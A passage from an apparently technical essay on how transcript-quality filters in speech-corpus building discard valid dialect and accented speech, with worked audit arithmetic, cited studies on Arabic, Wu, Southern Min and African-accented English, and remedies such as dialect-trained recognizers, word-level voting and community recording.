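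The third step matters because some people contribute far more clips than others. Suppose one dialect speaker supplies 900 clips, of which the filter keeps 95%, and nine others supply 100 each, of which it keeps 50%. The retention rate is 72.5% when counted by clip but 54.5% when averaged over speakers, and the second figure better describes how the filter treats the dialect's speakers. *Responsible Benchmarking* recommends averaging error rates in the same order, since clips from one person are not independent.

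### Separating noise from dialect

Auditors can match clips on noise without discarding the noisy ones by comparing quiet and noisy clips separately, as in this invented example.

| | Standard speakers | Dialect speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of clips that are noisy | 20% | 50% |
| Quiet clips kept | 95% | 80% |
| Noisy clips kept | 70% | 50% |
| All clips kept | 90% | 65% |

The overall gap is 25 points. If only 20% of the dialect clips were noisy, the filter would keep 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74% of them, and the gap would be 16 points. Noisier recordings therefore account for the other 9 points. An audit should report both the 25-point and the 16-point gap, because the corpus loses 35% of the dialect speech whatever the cause.

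Groups may also differ in ways that nobody thought to match. *Responsible Benchmarking* suggests checking for this by comparing middle-aged groups. Voices change little in middle age, so a large WER gap between two such groups is a sign that they differ in something other than age. In the raw Fair-speech data, speakers aged 31–45 had a higher WER than the other age groups, and men had a much higher WER than women. Both gaps disappeared on average when the researchers compared only groups that were alike in every other recorded respect, but the gap for Black speakers remained.

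### How many speakers are enough?

*Responsible Benchmarking* gives a formula for the number of speakers needed in each group to compare error rates. It works equally well for retention rates:

n = 2 × (z_α + z_β)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the smallest gap worth detecting and σ is the standard deviation between speakers. z_α is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the usual 95% confidence level, and z_β is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size δ.

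Suppose the auditors want to detect a 10-point gap in retention, and speakers' retention rates have a standard deviation of 25 points. They need 2 × 2.8² × 0.25² / 0.10² = 98 speakers in each group. For a 20-point gap, 25 would do. The paper's own example, with a 10-point gap and a standard deviation of 15 points, comes to about 35. (It presents the formula as a one-sided test, which would need only 28, but 35 is right for a two-sided one.)

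Recording more speech from the same people helps only a little, because it doesn't reduce the differences between them. Many existing collections therefore have too few speakers for this purpose. L2-ARCTIC has four for each first language, and the call-centre recordings have at most 16 for most accents. Even with 16 speakers per group and the same standard deviation of 25 points, an audit could reliably detect only gaps of about 25 points or more.

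### Listening to the rejected clips

In a corpus with checked transcripts, nearly every rejection is a mistake unless the audio is unusable. But people in such corpora often read prepared sentences into good microphones, so the results may not hold for web video. Auditors should therefore also sample the clips that the filter rejected from the real training pool. Listeners who know the dialect can check whether the words in each clip are audible and the caption is correct. If 60 of 100 sampled dialect clips pass both checks, the 95% confidence interval for the share of rejected dialect clips that are valid is roughly 50% to 70%.

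Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026), in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, propose rules for a similar exercise, but for testing recognizers. They want fluent members of the speech community on the panel for every variety. When judges disagree, community members should decide and write down their reasons, so that outsiders can't outvote them. The report should list the numbers of speakers and utterances, the devices and the recording conditions.

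*ATCCaps* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) did a small check of this kind on air traffic control radio. It kept between 2.23% and 6.68% of each month's audio, then inspected 25 removed samples for each of four reasons for removal.

| Reason for removal | Removals judged reasonable |
|---|---|
| No valid call sign | 23 of 25 |
| Too much noise | 25 of 25 |
| Too short | 24 of 25 |
| Malformed transcript | 24 of 25 |

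These results are encouraging, but 25 samples are too few to rule out a substantial error rate. Even 25 correct removals out of 25 is compatible with about 14% of such removals being wrong, and 23 out of 25 with about 26%. The check also covered only whether each removal fitted the rule, not whose speech the rule removed. The filter looked for call signs in a machine transcript, so it could have removed recordings of pilots whose accents led the recognizer to get the call sign wrong. ATCCaps doesn't report removals by accent.

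Annotators may find it easier to choose between two transcripts than to rate one. Samir, Ahn and colleagues built a test on this idea in *A Comparative Approach for Auditing Multilingual Phonetic Transcript Archives* (2025). The archive they audited had machine-made phonetic transcripts of speech in 77 languages. For each of 22 languages whose transcripts looked suspicious, an annotator listened to 20 random recordings and chose between the archive's transcript and one from a recognizer. A language failed if the annotator preferred the archive's transcript for five or fewer recordings.

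The cutoff of five wins comes from the binomial distribution. If the two transcripts were equally good, the archive's version would win five times or fewer in only 2% of tests. If its true chance of winning were 20%, the language would fail the test 80.4% of the time. Ten of the 22 languages failed. A second annotator rechecked 50 recordings from five of them and made the same choice in 43. Removing the ten languages from the archive's training data lowered a model's error rate by about a quarter on languages it had never seen.

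Auditors could apply the same test to the clips a filter rejects, dialect by dialect. The northern farmer's neighbours would hear 20 rejected clips and choose between the caption and the filtering model's transcript for each. If they preferred the model's transcript five times or fewer, the filter would be rejecting captions that are mostly better than the model's own transcripts. The neighbours would still have to mark clips where both texts are wrong. Samir and colleagues also warn that 20 samples can mislead if quality varies a lot within a language, and that a failed test doesn't always justify discarding the data, since some faults can be repaired.

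### When nobody knows the dialect

An audit of labelled recordings can't show how much dialect speech the web audio contained before filtering. Builders would have to label that audio to find out, and the obvious tool is a classifier that guesses a speaker's accent. Feng and colleagues propose using their classifier to add dialect labels to existing speech datasets.

Such classifiers are still fairly crude. *AccentCL* (Tseng, Quamer and colleagues, 2026) sorts English into just five regions, such as North America and South Asia. Its accuracy, averaged over the regions, is 77.1%. On the same test, Voxlect reached 65.8% and an older classifier 48.3%, though both were built for finer categories and lost points for answers outside the five regions. AccentCL puts all of Britain and Ireland in one category. Voxlect separates Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland but treats England as one region,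 so neither could distinguish the farmer from a newsreader in London.

Classifier errors distort the measured gap most when a dialect is rare. In the earlier example, 5% of the clips are in a dialect, and the filter keeps 40% of them and 92% of the rest. If a classifier finds 77% of the dialect clips but also mislabels 5% of the majority clips as dialect, more than half of the clips it labels as dialect are majority speech. The filter would keep about 69% of the clips labeled as dialect, and the measured gap would be 23 points when the true gap is 52. This assumes that the classifier's mistakes are independent of the filter's. If the classifier mainly detects the strongest accents, which the filter is also most likely to reject, the measured gap will be less understated and could be too large. Builders can estimate the classifier's error rates by having people label a random sample, as Deas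 and colleagues did for text.

Self-reported labels have other weaknesses. Common Voice makes giving an accent optional, and speakers who leave it out may differ from those who include it. Categories also vary between collections, and some reflect convenience more than speech. Voxlect, for example, gives the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia its own category because the dataset had so many recordings from there. Tseng and colleagues add that labels often follow national borders, even though accents from the southern and northeastern United States can differ more than American and Canadian ones.

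### The privacy cost

Better labels would require more personal information. A voice recording tagged with a village, an age and a dialect could identify the speaker to anyone who knows the area. The risk is greatest for the smallest groups, which are also the most easily lost from a corpus. *Responsible Benchmarking* notes that some countries forbid the analysis of ethnic minorities, and that Fair-speech leaves out children.

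Some communities may not want their speech in the corpus. Cunningham and colleagues argue that communities should be able to withdraw their recordings and control later uses, and that some may not want machines to recognize certain speech at all, for instance because they fear surveillance. An audit can respect this by relying on volunteers who have consented to the use of their recordings and dialect labels. Builders then need no personal details about the people in the web audio, and they can publish retention rates by group without releasing information about individual speakers.

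## What can keep valid dialect speech in the corpus?

If an audit shows that a filter rejects valid dialect speech, a better filtering model helps only if it makes fewer errors on the dialect. Suppose that in the earlier example a new recognizer lowers the majority's word error rate (WER) from 5% to 2% but leaves the dialect's at 15%. The overall WER falls from 5.5% to 2.65%, yet a 10% threshold still removes 60% of the dialect clips. The dialect's share of the corpus shrinks from 2.3% to 2.1% because more majority clips now pass.

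In *uDistil-Whisper*, Waheed and colleagues tested Whisper Large v2 and Large v3 on five common Arabic test sets and on television speech in five dialects. From v2 to v3, the average word error rate fell from 41.9% to 31.4% on the common test sets, but only from 68.2% to 67.7% on the television speech, where it rose for Jordanian and Palestinian. The newer version did help some dialects, with large improvements on the Egyptian and Moroccan sets among the common tests. Corpus builders would still have to check it on each dialect before relying on it.

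### Training the filter on the dialect

A surer remedy is to train the filtering model on the dialect. In *WenetSpeech-Wu*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2026) built an 8,000-hour corpus of Wu, a group of Chinese dialects that about 100 million people speak in and around Shanghai. To transcribe it, they first fine-tuned two existing recognizers on 880 hours of hand-transcribed Wu. The table gives the character error rate (CER) of these two and some general recognizers on just under 10 hours of test speech.

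| Recognizer | CER on Wu |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.0% |
| Whisper Medium | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 29.3% |
| Step-Audio2 mini | 26.7% |
| TeleSpeech, trained further on Wu | 23.9% |
| Step-Audio2, trained further on Wu | 15.6% |

Some of the highest figures may come from recognizers that transcribe Wu speech with Mandarin words, but a filter would still reject those clips. Newer general models may do better, but builders can only find out by testing them on Wu.

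Most of the work is transcribing speech by hand. At the subtitlers' pace of 13 to 18 hours of work per hour of audio, transcribing 880 hours would take 11,000 to 16,000 hours. Less audio may be enough, since the Arabic corpus that was filtered repeatedly started with about 60 hours per dialect.

If human transcripts of the audio already exist, builders can adapt a recognizer without transcribing anything. *WorldSpeech* matched recordings with official transcripts, kept the segments with a character error rate (CER) below 30%, and trained the recognizer on them. Matching the same recordings again with the improved recognizer increased the hours kept by 19.5% for Flemish, the Belgian variety of Dutch, and by up to 201.1% for other languages, the highest being Burmese. A third pass added only 4.3% on average. Retraining can recover rejected speech here because the human transcripts stay the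 same and the second pass includes the audio that the first rejected. But the recognizer learns only from segments that passed the first time, so a dialect with hardly any such segments might gain little.

The same team chose a recognizer for each language by testing up to three candidates on 10 hours of audio and picking the one that let the most segments pass the filter. Corpus builders could run the same test on 10 hours of dialect speech, for which a different model may work best.

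A filter adapted to a dialect can also exclude local varieties within that dialect. WenetSpeech-Wu covers eight local varieties, but its recognition test contains only Shanghainese, Suzhounese and speech mixed with Mandarin, so it can't show whether the adapted recognizers work as well for speakers from Wenzhou, for example. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the varieties are unevenly represented, and they could not assign about 37% of the recordings to any of the eight.

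### Two texts for one recording

Even when a recognizer transcribes dialect speech correctly, its output may differ from the caption. *WenetSpeech-Min* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a 10,000-hour corpus of Southern Min in which each clip has two transcripts, one in the dialect and one in written Mandarin. The Mandarin text comes from subtitles in the video or, if there are none, from a language model's translation of the dialect transcript.

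The two versions were meant for training and testing, but a filter could use them too. It would compare the recognizer's output with both texts and keep the clip if either fits. The farmer's clip with the dialect caption failed only because of the caption's spelling, so it would pass. This method requires a second text for every clip, and translation errors could still cause some rejections.

### Should both filters agree, or is one enough?

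Builders with two recognizers can compare each one's output with the caption, then keep either the clips that pass both checks or those that pass at least one. Suppose that 5% of the speech is in the dialect, as before, and that each check passes 92% of the majority's correctly captioned clips and 40% of the dialect's. Each check also catches 95% of the clips with wrong captions, and the two make their mistakes independently.

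| Rule | Majority clips kept | Dialect clips kept | Bad pairs kept | Dialect share of correct clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 92% | 40% | 5% | 2.3% |
| Both must pass the clip | 85% | 16% | 0.25% | 1.0% |
| Either may pass it | 99% | 64% | 9.75% | 3.3% |

The strict rule keeps a dialect clip only if both filters accept it, so it keeps 0.40 × 0.40 = 16% of dialect clips. The lenient rule drops a clip only if both filters reject it, so it loses 0.60 × 0.60 = 36% and keeps 64%. But the lenient rule also lets through almost twice as many bad pairs as a single filter and about 39 times as many as the strict rule.

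In practice the two filters won't be independent. If both recognizers learned mainly from standard web speech, neither has heard "yow" often enough to write it, and both may reject the same clip. Training one recognizer on another's transcripts makes this more likely. With a correlation r between the two decisions and a pass rate p for each filter, the share of clips that pass both is:

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

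For the dialect clips, p is 0.4. If r is 0.5, 28% pass both filters and 52% pass at least one, so the lenient rule recovers 12% of the dialect clips instead of 24%. If both filters always accept and reject the same clips, adding the second has no effect.

Recognizers from different companies tend to do poorly on the same dialects. The table shows the WERs (%) that Waheed and colleagues report for the Arabic television speech.

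| Recognizer | Jordanian | Palestinian | Emirati | Yemeni | Algerian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 45.5 | 52.4 | 58.8 | 64.7 | 83.6 |
| SeamlessM4T Large v2 (Meta) | 41.5 | 49.5 | 55.9 | 69.7 | 92.1 |
| Whisper Large v3 (OpenAI) | 43.6 | 53.4 | 63.4 | 76.1 | 101.9 |

All three recognizers rank the dialects in the same order. The figures don't show whether the recognizers fail on the same Algerian clips, but with WERs this high, few clips would pass an ordinary threshold with any of them, so accepting a clip that passes with just one would add few clips to the corpus.

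For audio without captions, builders usually require the machine transcripts to agree, as Universal-1's developers did. Carofilis, Rangappa and colleagues (2025) measured how much speech this can exclude in *Better Semi-supervised Learning for Multi-domain ASR Through Incremental Retraining and Data Filtering*. They had three recognizers transcribe telephone conversations and kept a segment only if the transcripts differed by less than 5% of characters on average. This kept 17.7 of 100 hours. The kept transcripts had a word error rate of 5.6%, compared with 27.8% for the rest.

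Training on the cleaner transcripts reduced errors only slightly. On the same kind of conversations, a recognizer trained on segments that passed had a WER of 11.6%, compared with 11.9% for one trained on the same number of hours chosen at random. On calls to service centres, the WERs were 10.8% and 11.3%. Carofilis and colleagues give no results by dialect, but an improvement of less than a percentage point is a small benefit from a rule that would discard most dialect speech.

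### Voting on words

Recognizers can also combine their transcripts before any filter judges the result. Software lines up the transcripts and takes the most common word at each position, a method called ROVER. If three recognizers each get 15% of a dialect's words wrong, independently, at least two of them are wrong on only about 6% of the words:

3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³ ≈ 0.061

At that error rate, 88% of the dialect's 20-word clips would pass a 10% threshold, compared with 40% for one recognizer. Voting on whole clips would instead lower the pass rate. If three filters each pass 40% of the dialect clips and a clip needs two votes, only 35% survive, because a majority vote is wrong more often than its members when each is usually wrong. Voting on words helps when each recognizer usually gets the word right, so it can't keep Algerian speech in the corpus if most recognizers get most of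 its words wrong. Mistakes that recognizers share make it less effective in every dialect.

The WenetSpeech corpora get their transcripts from word-by-word voting among speech recognizers. In *WenetSpeech-Yue*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) combined three existing recognizers to label 21,800 hours of Cantonese. They chose systems with different designs and training data so that the errors would differ. They scored each clip by the average share of votes that the winning text received, and kept clips that scored above 0.6. If only two of the three recognizers agree at every position, the clip scores 0.67, so the rule doesn't require unanimity.

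Li and colleagues leave a transcript out of the vote if it differs too much from the other two. This could work against dialects, because the excluded transcript could be the only correct one when the speaker uses an unusual local variety. Wang and colleagues reduce this risk for Wu by giving their four recognizers different weights, which they chose by trying many combinations.

Zhang and colleagues took adaptation furthest by training all three of their recognizers on the same 1,600 hours of hand-checked Southern Min before the vote. This should make each recognizer more accurate on the dialect, but it may also make their mistakes more alike. The researchers don't report how often the recognizers make the same mistakes.

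Models trained on these corpora recognize the dialects much better. Whisper Medium's CER on the Wu test fell from 78.2% to 14.3%. On the Southern Min test, further training on the new corpus lowered Qwen3-ASR's CER from 34.6% to 17.6%. These gains show that voted transcripts are good enough to learn from, but none of the experiments compares them with transcripts from the best single recognizer. The papers describe in detail what stayed in each corpus but don't report how much speech the checks removed.

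Li and colleagues add a final step in which a language model corrects the grammar, word choice and names in the voted transcript. This is risky for dialects because the model may replace correct dialect grammar with the standard form. In *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition* (2025), a language model changed "what" to the more standard "what's", although the recognizer had given "what" a high confidence score. When the language model also received the confidence scores, it kept "what". A language model could similarly change "she working" in African American English to "she's working".

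Correcting transcripts can also help. *Swiss Parliaments Corpus Re-Imagined (SPC_R)* (2025) describes a language model that corrected transcripts of parliamentary speech using retrieved background text and rules for the Bernese dialect. Together with slower, more thorough recognition settings, these corrections lowered the WER from 15.7% to 11.1% on 50 minutes of speech. The number of correct names and similar terms rose from 52 out of 72 to all 72.

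### Filters that don't need a human transcript

Waheed and colleagues compared several ways to judge machine transcripts when they trained smaller copies of Whisper, called student models, on Arabic transcripts that Whisper had produced. One filter measured how far Whisper's text differed from that of a second recognizer, SeamlessM4T. Another used a model that turns both speech and text into vectors, and kept clips whose two vectors pointed in similar directions. Each filter removed about a quarter of the clips. The table gives the WER (%) of the larger student model on eight dialects, including with the earlier filter that compares Whisper's text with a human transcript.

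| Dialect | No filter | Human transcript | Second recognizer | Speech–text similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algerian | 93.2 | 86.6 | 85.6 | 82.1 |
| Egyptian | 66.6 | 65.1 | 61.8 | 58.8 |
| Emirati | 63.8 | 63.0 | 59.1 | 57.2 |
| Jordanian | 48.1 | 51.0 | 46.2 | 45.5 |
| Mauritanian | 95.3 | 89.2 | 87.9 | 86.0 |
| Moroccan | 86.0 | 87.1 | 84.5 | 85.5 |
| Palestinian | 58.3 | 59.9 | 57.8 | 53.3 |
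| Yemeni | 68.8 | 69.8 | 64.8 | 63.3 |
| Average | 72.5 | 71.5 | 68.5 | 66.5 |

Both new filters did better than no filter on every dialect. The similarity filter may have an advantage for dialects because it compares meaning and doesn't count a different spelling as a wrong word. But it wasn't always the best. With the smaller student model, its average error rate was 75.6%, compared with 71.9% for the second recognizer and 71.3% for the human transcripts. When the training pool grew from 100 to 500 hours, the human-transcript filter gave the larger student its best results on the five television dialects.

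The filters also make many mistakes about individual clips. Given a random pair of transcripts, one badly wrong and one better, the second recognizer ranks them correctly about 82% of the time and the similarity score about 77%, compared with 68% for Whisper's own confidence and 50% for guessing. The results support using these filters when training on machine transcripts, but they don't show that the filters keep more dialect speech without removal counts for each dialect.

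### Don't looser filters let in bad transcripts?

Keeping a pair if either of two independent filters accepts it lets in more bad pairs, but they can still be a small share of the corpus. Suppose 10% of the pairs in each group are bad. With one filter, about 1.4% of the remaining dialect pairs are bad. When either filter can accept a pair, the share is about 1.7%, because the rule also admits many more good dialect pairs. For majority speech, the share rises from 0.6% to 1.1%.

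In a pool of 1,000 pairs, the two filters would disagree on about 157, of which 9 or 10 would be bad. Builders who discard every disputed pair would lose about 147 good ones to remove those 9 or 10. These figures assume that both filters catch 95% of bad pairs. A caption with one wrong word is much harder to catch than an advertisement, so the real share of faulty text would be higher.

The objection is stronger for pseudo-labels, as the Arabic and Indian-accent experiments showed. But builders who reject a machine transcript can still store the audio until a better recognizer is available.

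Builders can also use doubtful transcripts early in training and reliable ones at the end. Wang and colleagues first trained their Wu recognizers on 7,388 hours of speech whose transcripts had a confidence above 0.6, then on 795 hours above 0.85. A single threshold at 0.85 would have excluded about nine tenths of the speech. They didn't test that alternative, so the benefit of two stages remains unmeasured.

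### Separate thresholds for separate groups

In the binomial example, a 10% threshold keeps 92% of the majority clips. To keep a similar share of the dialect clips (93%), builders would need a 25% threshold for the dialect. Unrelated captions would still fail, but more captions with a few wrong words would pass.

Builders can apply a separate threshold to dialect speech only if they know which clips are in the dialect, and accent classifiers are still too crude to identify them reliably. Setting a threshold for each channel or speaker avoids this problem. Builders could also keep the best-scoring 90% of clips from each group, but this would discard a tenth of a group's clips even if every caption were correct. If one group's captions really were worse, it would keep too many bad ones. No published study appears to have compared a common threshold with separate ones for dialects.

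### Deciding what a rejection means

*From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* sets out a rule for which clips to discard. It distinguishes the following cases:

- **Hard but valid speech** stays in the corpus. This includes accents, dialect pronunciation, switching between languages, background noise and rare names.
- **Invalid training pairs**, such as missing audio, corrupted text or transcribers' marks written as if they were words, need correction or removal.
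- **Exclusions that define an experiment** may remove valid speech, but every result must mention them.

When the category is unclear, a speaker of the language decides. For example, a Kalenjin speaker confirmed that "[cs]" and "[pause]" in the transcripts were notes, not spoken words. The project removed the marks and kept the speech around them.

The software rejected 25,277 of the 117,564 Dholuo items (21.5%) without using an error threshold. Nearly half of the rejected items had no transcript, and 44% were too long. A long recording may be valid, so even this project lost speech for technical reasons. For Kalenjin, the project also excluded every item with fewer than three words, because the recognizer tended to add words to short clips. The paper doesn't test how this rule affects recognition or formally compare groups of speakers.

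Human review takes less time if builders know which recordings are likely to contain the dialect. In a 10,000-hour pool with 500 hours of dialect speech and 10% bad pairs, the 10% threshold would reject about 1,900 hours, but only about 320 of them would be in the dialect. Reviewers who can pick out channels from the dialect's region could therefore skip most of the rejected audio.

WorldSpeech leaves some filtering decisions to later users by publishing the CER for each segment, so that they can choose a stricter threshold or examine the worst-scoring speech. It also flags segments that fail a language check on the text instead of deleting them, and suggests that other researchers might use them to study accented speech. However, the published scores cover only segments within the 30% CER limit, which WorldSpeech acknowledges favours audio that is easy to transcribe. Anyone who wants the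 excluded segments has to run the matching software again with a looser limit.

A corpus can also record sound-quality scores without using them to exclude speech. Half of the archive television in WenetSpeech-Min, by duration, scores below 1.0 on an automatic quality measure, compared with 6.9% of the material from other sources. Zhang and colleagues kept the archive television because its dramas contain emotional speech and conversations between several people, which cleaner recordings might lack.

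### Saving the hardest clips for later

An uncertain transcript may improve once the recognizer has learned more. In *Confidence Score Guided Incremental and Speaker Adaptive Pseudo-Labeling*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used this idea for recordings of elderly people in English and Cantonese. They warn that an ordinary confidence filter risks discarding everything from speakers with severe articulation problems, so they rank each speaker's clips separately:

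1. Train Whisper on hand-transcribed speech from a tenth of the speakers, and have it transcribe the others.
2. Sort each speaker's clips by confidence and divide them into fifths.
3. Train the recognizer on the best fifth from every speaker, together with the hand-transcribed speech.
4. Use the improved recognizer to transcribe the next fifth again, add the result to the training data, and repeat.

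On the English recordings, training on all the machine transcripts at once gave a WER of 23.4%. Discarding the 20% with the lowest confidence reduced it to 22.8%, and adding the remaining clips in stages reduced it to 22.5%. When the recognizer also learned a small set of parameters for each speaker, the WER fell to 21.9%.

That best result leaves out the fifth of each speaker's clips that the recognizer was least confident about. Including them gave 22.1%, although more than half the words in their transcripts were wrong even after the recognizer had improved. The added clips therefore did little harm but didn't help. The method takes several rounds of training and needs known speaker identities, which web audio often lacks. Age also affects speech differently from dialect, so builders would have to test the method on dialect speakers before relying on it.

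### Correcting inherited mistakes

Another approach keeps the wrong pseudo-labels and corrects the model that has learned from them. Lin and colleagues do this in *Pseudo2Real*. They take speakers whose recordings have human transcripts and train two copies of a recognizer on the same audio, one with the human text and one with machine text. Subtracting the second model's parameters from the first's gives a correction, τ. They add part of it to a model trained on machine transcripts of other accents:

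corrected model = model trained on machine text + λτ

If a parameter is 0.50 after training on human transcripts and 0.40 after training on machine transcripts, its correction is 0.10. Multiplying it by λ = 0.3 and adding the result to a value of 0.70 in the other model gives 0.73. The method assumes that machine transcripts cause similar mistakes across accents.

The correction lowered Whisper Tiny's average WER across ten African accents of English from 89.3% to 57.7%, and it turned "is a vice" back into "survives". For Whisper Small, the average fell only from 47.2% to 45.0%, and the WER on Hausa-accented English rose from 58.2% to 78.0%. When Whisper Large supplied the transcripts for Whisper Small, the correction made almost no difference on average. Averaging separate corrections for eight clusters of similar voices lowered the WER in that case from 45.3% to 41.9%, but required training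 16 extra models.

Builders who use this method can keep accented audio with imperfect text, but correction can't replace speech they have already discarded. They also need human transcripts of speech with similar errors. The Hausa result shows that they should test the corrected model on each accent.

### Recording new speech

If no recognizer can judge the speech reliably, communities can record it again with text they trust. *The NaijaVoices Dataset* (Emezue, The NaijaVoices Community and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,838 hours of Igbo, Hausa and Yoruba from 5,455 speakers. For each language, 48 people wrote sentences on 100 themes, such as traditional ways of counting, and two reviewers checked each batch. Trained facilitators then explained the project in their own communities and guided volunteers through the recordings. Other reviewers listened to samples. The recording required mostly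 people and organization, yet the team reached more than 5,000 speakers in three months.

Whisper Large had a word error rate (WER) above 100% on test recordings in Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba. A filter based on that model would probably have rejected most of this speech, even though people had written and checked the text. After training on the new recordings, the much smaller Whisper Small had a WER of 21% on Hausa, 54% on Igbo and 58% on Yoruba.

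NaijaVoices recorded languages, not dialects, and its method would need changes to capture dialect speech. The volunteers read prepared sentences, which gave them little chance to use their own grammar. Facilitators also made sure that volunteers pronounced words correctly. If they accepted only the standard pronunciation, they would remove the dialect before a recognizer processed any recordings. A dialect project would need facilitators who accept local forms, and some unscripted conversation. It would also need to recruit older speakers, since only 8.4% of NaijaVoices participants were 30 or over.
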